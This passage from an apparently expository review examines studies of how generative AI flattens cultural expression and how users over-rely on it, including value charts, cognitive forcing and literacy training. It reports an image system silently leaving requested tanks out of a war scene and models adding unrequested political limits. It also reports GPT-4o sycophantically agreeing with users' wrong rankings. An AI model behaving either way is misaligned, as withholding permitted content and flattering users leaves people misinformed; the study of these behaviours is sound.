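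One pilot participant asked for a war scene with tanks, and the system left the tanks out. Tanks existed in the 1930s, and Japan invaded China in 1937. A historian would have to determine whether any came near Kaiping, but the participant received a peaceful scene with no indication that this was uncertain. The language model that applies the rules may also add its own limits, since Chinese models tend to avoid subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

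Having no rules is not neutral either. In a study by He and colleagues, 20 people created images of a heritage site they knew well and of one in Hong Kong they didn't. They were more likely to overlook mistakes and biases in the images of the unfamiliar site. Outsiders therefore have the most to gain from guardrails, but local people may need a way to overrule them.

In *From Remembering to Shaping*, Yang, Nah and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people try to express their own memories. Nine pairs of people who had lived, worked or studied in Shanghai for at least three years each built a street together in virtual reality. They described objects aloud, a researcher typed the descriptions, and AI models turned them into three-dimensional shapes that the pair could move around.

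The general image model often produced a cliché of China. When a participant asked for a building that mixed Chinese and Western styles, the model added lanterns, steeply curved roofs and a lot of red. "It looks like a building from the underworld," the participant said. The researchers had therefore prepared an optional add-on, trained on 312 images of Shanghai's local architecture. With it, even the short request "a red restaurant" produced a building that one pair accepted as Shanghai. But the researchers had chosen the images, so the add-on also contained their idea of the city, and it covered only one style from one area.

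Some participants ended up with scenes that differed from what they had set out to build. One pair asked for a building with a cat-shaped neon sign, got only the sign, and made neon the theme of the street. Another pair built a narrow lane from memory, found it oppressive to walk through, and widened it. "We wanted a narrow street, but now we have an avenue," one of them said. Yang and colleagues see a risk that generated content will shape memories instead of representing them. The neon sign is the better example of this, because the second pair chose to widen the lane. The task was also to build a street "as you imagine it", which allowed participants to depart from their memories. Nobody tested whether they later remembered the real streets differently.

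A stricter system could have prevented these changes, but it would have needed rules about what Shanghai looks like. One pair disagreed about that, with one participant thinking of the old alleyways and the other of a modern metropolis, and they settled on a tower with traditional elements. Another participant remembered a breakfast shop with a big steamer at its entrance, a detail that rules based on official records might omit. The participants' memories were also limited in range, since only two of the 18 came from Shanghai and none was over 40.

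Yang and colleagues suggest that communities should be able to inspect the training data of local models and help choose it. Han and colleagues also call for shared control over such systems, and one of their museum visitors asked for a mode with more freedom. Designers could also have the system enforce rules that photographs can support, such as one about a roofline. For who lived in a tower or what happened there, the system could instead show visitors several accounts and name the person or institution behind each, much as the Live Aid database records the source of every summary it adds.

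## Showing users a model's values and asking them to justify their choices

A museum can write rules for its own image generator, but most people use general tools whose instructions they never see. Researchers have therefore also tried to change how people use a model, by preparing them beforehand or by making them stop and think before they accept its text. Gao and colleagues tested the first approach with 149 writers, 73 from India and 76 from the United States. They showed some of the writers a bar chart of the model's supposed values beforehand, then measured how much of its text the writers kept.

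### How the researchers made the chart

Gao's team chose 15 of the more than 200 questions in the World Values Survey, picking ones that seemed concrete and easy to compare with one's own views. The questions cover social life, trust, security and religion. The researchers put each one to GPT-4o at least ten times and took its average rating or most common choice. In the chart, GPT-4o's answers rate family, friends and work as very important and politics as not important at all. They rate the importance of God at 7 out of 10, but religion as "not very important".

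Khan and colleagues found that reordering the options can change a model's answers to such questions, so another team might have charted the same model differently. Gao and colleagues do not present their chart as an accurate measurement. They call the answers "framed" values because they wanted to find out whether people write differently once they think of the AI as having values at all.

Every participant then wrote two short texts with GPT-4o's autocomplete, the first about a favourite food or holiday and the second about a favourite public figure or a request for leave. All four groups also answered the 15 questions themselves, but one group did so only after writing:

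| Group | People | Before writing | AI reliance | Similarity of essays | Essays with personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | Survey | 0.364 | 0.531 | 38.8% |
| Chart first | 39 | Chart | 0.238 | 0.462 | 60.3% |
| Survey, then chart | 34 | Survey and chart | 0.297 | 0.581 | 39.6% |
| Survey, then comparison | 36 | Survey and a chart comparing their answers with the model's | 0.322 | 0.596 | 29.1% |

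### Whether the chart reduced reliance

The paper's headline result is that the chart reduced reliance by an average of 20 per cent across the three groups that saw one. The fall was statistically significant only in the chart-first group, where it was 35 per cent. The falls of 18 and 12 per cent in the other two groups could easily be due to chance. A single test across all four groups found no significant difference (p = 0.127), meaning that differences at least this large would turn up about one time in eight if the chart had no effect.

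The chart alone may not explain even the 35 per cent fall. The chart-first group had seen the chart, but unlike the baseline group, it had not yet taken the survey. People in the baseline group had just answered 15 questions about God, politics and trust, which may have made them more tired and more willing to accept help. A fairer test compares the baseline with the group that took the survey and then saw the same chart, because those groups differ only in the chart. Reliance was 0.297 in that group and 0.364 in the baseline, not a significant difference. A fifth group, with neither the survey nor the chart before writing, would show whether the survey matters.

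The published test also counts each person's two essays as if two different people had written them, although someone who likes pressing Tab will probably do so in both. If r is the correlation between a person's two reliance scores, the test statistic should be about

t / √(1 + r)

The published t is 2.54. The researchers made three comparisons, so they set a strict threshold, which requires a t of about 2.17 with one score per person. The result misses that threshold if r is above 0.37, which seems quite likely for a habit such as accepting suggestions.

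Indians and Americans both seemed to respond. Between the baseline and the chart-first group, reliance fell from 0.510 to 0.357 among Indians and from 0.219 to 0.113 among Americans. The paper reports the Indian fall as 30.1 per cent, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point. That margin can't be right for two groups of 20 people whose scores varied widely. An ordinary calculation gives a range from a few per cent to more than 50 per cent.

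Gao and colleagues had expected the comparison with people's own values to work best, but it had the smallest effect. They suggest that a side-by-side chart may have made the AI seem more like a person and therefore easier to trust, or that people disliked seeing their values reduced to bars. Both groups with weaker results had also taken the survey first, so the survey is another possible explanation.

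In a further analysis, people whose answers differed more from the chart relied less on the model, mainly when the difference concerned social values such as the importance of friends. Seeing the chart could have made people more cautious when the model's values differed from their own. But the analysis didn't control for nationality. Americans relied less on the model in general, so if their answers also differed more from the chart, nationality could explain the link.

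### Similarity and personal details

Essays by the chart-first group were less alike than those by the baseline group, with an average cosine similarity of 0.462 compared with 0.531. Similarity in the other two groups was 0.050 and 0.065 higher than in the baseline. The researchers tested only for a decrease, so they report these increases as no improvement. The increases deserve the same attention as the decrease of 0.069 because they are nearly as large.

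Differences of this size can easily arise by chance with 34 to 40 people in a group. That seems more likely than the chart making essays more distinctive on its own but more alike when people take a survey first. The test also treated overlapping pairs of essays as independent, as Agarwal and colleagues' test did. The mix of topics may matter too, because each person's topic was left to chance, and 20 emails asking for leave probably resemble each other more than 20 essays about celebrities do.

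The researchers also read the essays, and these results are more relevant to cultural flattening. In the chart-first group, 60.3 per cent of the essays had a personal story or a specific reason, compared with 38.8 per cent in the baseline. One person described an elf who delivered new pyjamas at Christmas, and another described a cornbread recipe that other women in a small town coveted. Emails to the boss stayed vague in all four groups, and only 16.4 per cent gave a specific reason for the leave.

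This kind of detail goes missing when a writer accepts "the lights and sweets". However, a single researcher coded the essays, and the groups differed in the same pattern as before, with no gain when the survey came first. A family's pyjama tradition is also personal and may not reflect its culture. Gao and colleagues did not count named dishes, rituals or places.

### A chart that did not describe the suggestions

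Participants saw 21,557 suggestions. Gao's team had GPT-4o judge whether each supported, contradicted or was unrelated to each of the 15 values. About 35 per cent supported the importance of leisure and 30 per cent the importance of family. For each of the other 13 values, at least 85 per cent of the suggestions were unrelated. Less than 1 per cent contradicted any given value.

The chart can't have helped people identify slanted suggestions, because few suggestions expressed the values it showed. If it worked, it probably made people more careful in general or reminded them that the essay was supposed to be theirs. A chart unrelated to the model's values might have done the same. Gao and colleagues consider it an advantage that the chart does not have to match the suggestions, but a company that showed its users an inaccurate chart would be misleading them, even if the chart improved their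 essays.

A more useful overview would describe what the tool does on the user's task. For the autocomplete in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, designers could tell writers during onboarding to expect pizza and Christmas as the first suggestions, because the tool has no information about them until they type. Nobody seems to have tested such a message.

Ma, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy through Reflections on Prompts*, used a party game to teach people about image generators' defaults. Three players see a picture and try to make an image generator reproduce it from as few words as possible. They must guess what the model will fill in, for instance that "CEO" will produce a middle-aged white man. They then vote on the closest copy and discuss the prompts. Among 30 players, accurate answers to questions about image generators rose from 38 to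 73 per cent. The study had no control group and did not measure whether players later relied less on a model. However, its lesson about defaults is closer to the problem of flattening than a chart of a model's values is.

### Cognitive forcing

Onboarding happens before the work starts, so people may have forgotten it by the time a suggestion appears. Another option is to interrupt them as they make a decision. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, or have to rule out a second diagnosis before they settle on the first. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions because they move people from quick, habitual judgement to slower analysis.

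Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI recommended a swap and explained it, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs, which made them click to see the advice, decide for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

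When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people chose it 64 per cent of the time if they saw the advice immediately, and 48 per cent of the time with a forcing design. The forcing designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. People with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs undid less than half of the damage from bad advice.

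They also did not improve results overall. Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 56 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 57 per cent with forcing. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with forcing, roughly 67 per cent compared with 72. Presumably some of them ignored good advice or never asked for it.

Although the forcing designs helped users, they were rated as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. Trust and willingness to use the system were also slightly lower, but not significantly. Users who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that designs for customer satisfaction may remove the features that protect people.

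The benefit was also somewhat uneven. Forcing helped people find the right ingredient whether or not they generally enjoyed mental effort. But when the AI was wrong, only those who enjoyed such effort became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. Their success rate rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while the others' rose from 3 to 6 per cent.

A later study, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), used a task closer to writing. In one of its two experiments, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with the help of suggested solutions. Some suggestions came with only part of an explanation, so people had to work out the rest. The study reports that these partial explanations reduced over-reliance.

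### A written reason for each decision

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested a forcing function for writers, which was to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion. The participants were students on a data science course at an American university. Each had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to settle a debate about teaching methods. GPT-4.1 then suggested eight changes to the draft. The researchers had designed the instructions so that four suggestions would be sound and four would each have a particular flaw. The last column of this table adds invented examples of how the same flaws might look in writing about a culture:

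| Flaw | What the suggestion did | Possible cultural equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Cited an invented or misused theory with fictitious references | A made-up legend about the origin of a festival |
| Decontextualisation | Recommended data that had nothing to do with the proposal | A north Indian custom in an essay about a Tamil family |
| Invalid inference | Drew an illogical conclusion from possible results | A claim that all Indians are vegetarian because one Onam feast was |
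| Genre mismatch | Moved the main hypothesis behind a long background section | A blunt opening for a Japanese email to the boss |

The main comparison involved 129 students. A random half only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the other half also had to write a brief reason. Students who gave reasons accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions and 86 per cent of the sound ones, compared with 65 and 81 per cent among those who didn't. The drop was significant for each of the four flaws, but the rise for sound suggestions was not significant.

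The statistical evidence is stronger than for the value chart because the analysis accounted for each student making eight decisions. The effect is also large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

Extra clicks alone made little difference. A third group could accept all eight suggestions at once, as many commercial assistants allow, and 32 per cent did so. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31 per cent still accepted everything. Only 16 per cent of those who had to give reasons did so, although the difference between 31 and 16 per cent narrowly missed statistical significance.

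Every student also saw a standard notice that AI-generated content can include mistakes, so the experiment can't measure whether the notice helped. But it wasn't enough, since students who had only the notice and separate decisions still accepted nearly two-thirds of the flawed suggestions.

It is less clear why giving reasons helped. Students who accepted only some suggestions took a median of 297 seconds over their decisions when they had to write reasons and 121 seconds when they didn't, so the extra time might explain part of the benefit. Students may also have taken the request as a hint that something was wrong with the suggestions, but Tao and colleagues point out that suspicion alone should also have lowered acceptance of the sound suggestions, and it didn't. To separate the effect of time from that of reasoning, they propose a group that has to write something equally long that isn't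 a judgement.

### The reasons students gave

Many of the reasons were shallow. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they often wrote something like "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on a rule of thumb, such as "extra evidence always nice", to justify accepting a theory that did not exist. Some repeated the model's argument that the change would improve the flow. A few pasted the same phrase, "Not really necessary", under every flawed suggestion they rejected.

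Students were good at spotting faulty logic, which they could do by reading carefully, but much worse at spotting an invented source. The most common reason they gave for rejecting the fabricated theory was that it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it. Of the 24 students who gave this reason, 18 gave no other. Only 14 students mentioned that something was factually wrong, and some of these had looked for the theory or the journal and found nothing.

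The experiment counts all of these rejections as successes. Yet a student who rejects a false theory only because it disagrees with her would probably reject a true one for the same reason, and good academic writing must address opposing evidence. The fall from 65 to 41 per cent therefore overstates how much better students became at judging the content.

Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally see. This made the experiment efficient, but it may have kept students alert. If only one suggestion in 50 had a flaw, they might soon have begun to write "worth adding" without reading. The task was also ungraded. Students might take more care over reasons that counted toward a grade, or ask a chatbot to write them. The researchers did not assess whether the revised proposals were better.

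### Reasons for cultural suggestions

None of the four flaws is flattening, so a writer asked to justify "the lights and sweets" could truthfully answer that her family has both. To catch the loss, the question would have to mention what the suggestion replaces, for instance by asking whether it describes her family's Diwali better than what she was about to write. Tao and colleagues also recommend questions that are more specific than a general request for a reason, though they did not test any.

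Another obstacle is the number of choices users would have to justify. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people saw about 46 suggestions per text and accepted nearly six. Justifying each accepted suggestion would mean writing about six explanations for an essay that could be as short as 50 words, and most people would turn the feature off. The method suits a list of edits to a finished draft much better. For example, in the study where models changed "Respected sir" to "Hello", a writer who had to comment on that change might have noticed that it made the email less polite. With autocomplete, people might tolerate only a single question at the end.

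Asking people to write before they see suggestions, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, seems better suited to preventing flattening. Someone who has listed the worship of Lakshmi, the lamps and the cows can check the finished essay against the list. But autocomplete then saves less time, and many people use it to save time.

### Training people to use a model

Schools and employers are more likely to offer a course than to redesign a writing tool. But Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that most evidence for such courses comes from knowledge tests, interviews or participants' self-reports. A few recent trials have instead measured what people did after a course.

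Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian school students a roughly four-minute text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it well. A control group read only a general introduction. Both groups then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on half of them.

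*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer, more practical workshop. For two hours, French pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned why models make mistakes and practised improving prompts and checking answers. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the model needed. A control group solved the same problems without taking the workshop.

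Both trials, like the one with written reasons, recorded how often people accepted good and bad material. The difference between the two rates shows how well they told them apart:

| Measure | Good material accepted | Bad material accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues: written reasons | 81% → 86% | 65% → 41% | 16 → 45 |
| Clerc and colleagues: workshop | 79% → 74% | 67% → 52% | 13 → 23 |
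| Puppart and Aru: short text | 81% → 63% | 56% → 49% | 25 → 14 |

The figures before each arrow are for people without the measure. The three rows come from different tasks, so the sizes of the effects are not strictly comparable, but the patterns differ. The short text made students more suspicious of all advice. They rejected significantly more good advice and followed slightly less bad advice, though thelower figure for bad advice could be due to chance. With only 36 students, the trial could have missed a real benefit. Students who had read the full text also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so a questionnaire alone would have made the text look successful.

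In the workshop study, the pupils who had attended accepted significantly fewer of the bad prompts, but they were not significantly more selective. The clearer result was that, after using a bad prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent in the control group. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. In this study too, pupils' self-reports were a poor guide to their behaviour.

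Training users can also change the answers they get from a model. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sixty adults ranked items for survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and revised them. The more wrong items people started with, the more wrong items GPT-4o recommended. All the participants then watched a video about sycophancy. A second video taught some of them to leave their assumptions out of a prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence, while the others learned general prompting tips.

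After the training, the model was much less likely to put a user's wrong items at exactly the same rank as the user had. But it repeated as many wrong items as before, and people's final rankings were no better. For cultural questions, this suggests that asking for a second opinion has limits. A user who asks about "the Indian Christmas, Diwali" has already framed Diwali in terms of Christmas, and may receive an answer built around that comparison even after some training in how to ask.

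The most encouraging result comes from *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered trial with 274 American adults. Half of them played a language model in training, predicting the next word, imitating example answers and choosing between responses for a reward. Some exercises covered stereotypes and persuasion. The other half watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them without giving a cause, or recommended a "Featured" hotel.

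The odds of being persuaded were 42 per cent lower after the role-play. If half of the people would otherwise have been persuaded, about 37 per cent would be persuaded after it. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and plausible reductions in the odds range from 4 to 65 per cent. People also gave in less often to the request for a real charity, so some of the effect may be general resistance, as with the Estonian students. The hotel task most resembles a biased default, since the chatbot steered people by what it put first. But choosing a hotel is a single decision, whereas autocomplete offers dozens of suggestions that people hardly notice.

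### Less model text, better choices and unchanged opinions

These interventions target different outcomes, and success at one does not imply success at another. Gao and colleagues measured how much of the model's text people kept. Tao and colleagues measured whether people kept the right suggestions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, whose warnings failed, measured whether people's opinions changed.

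A value chart may have seemed to work where warnings had not because Gao and colleagues measured reliance on the AI and did not compare participants' opinions before and after writing. A chart could halve a writer's AI reliance score without protecting her opinions, since even people who accepted no suggestions changed their opinions in Williams-Ceci's first experiment. The chart results therefore don't contradict the finding that warnings failed.

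The explanation does not cover Röttger and colleagues' study, which also measured behaviour but whose pop-up messages still failed. Their participants had a finished paragraph to alter, which takes more effort than ignoring a ten-word suggestion. There may also be less to explain, because the chart's effect was uncertain to begin with and could not be distinguished from chance whenever people took the survey first.

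A fall in reliance isn't always desirable either. Gao and colleagues accept that people should still be able to use suggestions that help them, but the reliance score doesn't show whether the 0.126 drop came from useful text or filler. In the Estonian trial, students followed ChatGPT less often, but the additional answers they rejected were mostly correct.

Requiring users to justify their choices in writing improves those choices, but it could make their opinions harder to protect from the model's influence. If people come to believe what they help to write, explaining why a one-sided argument is convincing could strengthen their belief in it, because the explanation is another argument for it. Students who accepted flawed suggestions often did something similar, repeating the model's case in their own words. The requirement might therefore lead people to accept fewer biased suggestions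 but believe the ones they accept more firmly, though no one has tested this.

All of these measures depend on what users already know. Tao and colleagues observe that students who recognised the fabricated theory often knew the research on learning, and they worry that asking for written reasons will mainly help those who are already well prepared. In cultural writing, the measures favour people describing their own lives. An American pupil writing a school report on Diwali can pause over a sentence as long as an Indian writer would and still have no reason to notice that the worship of Lakshmi is missing.
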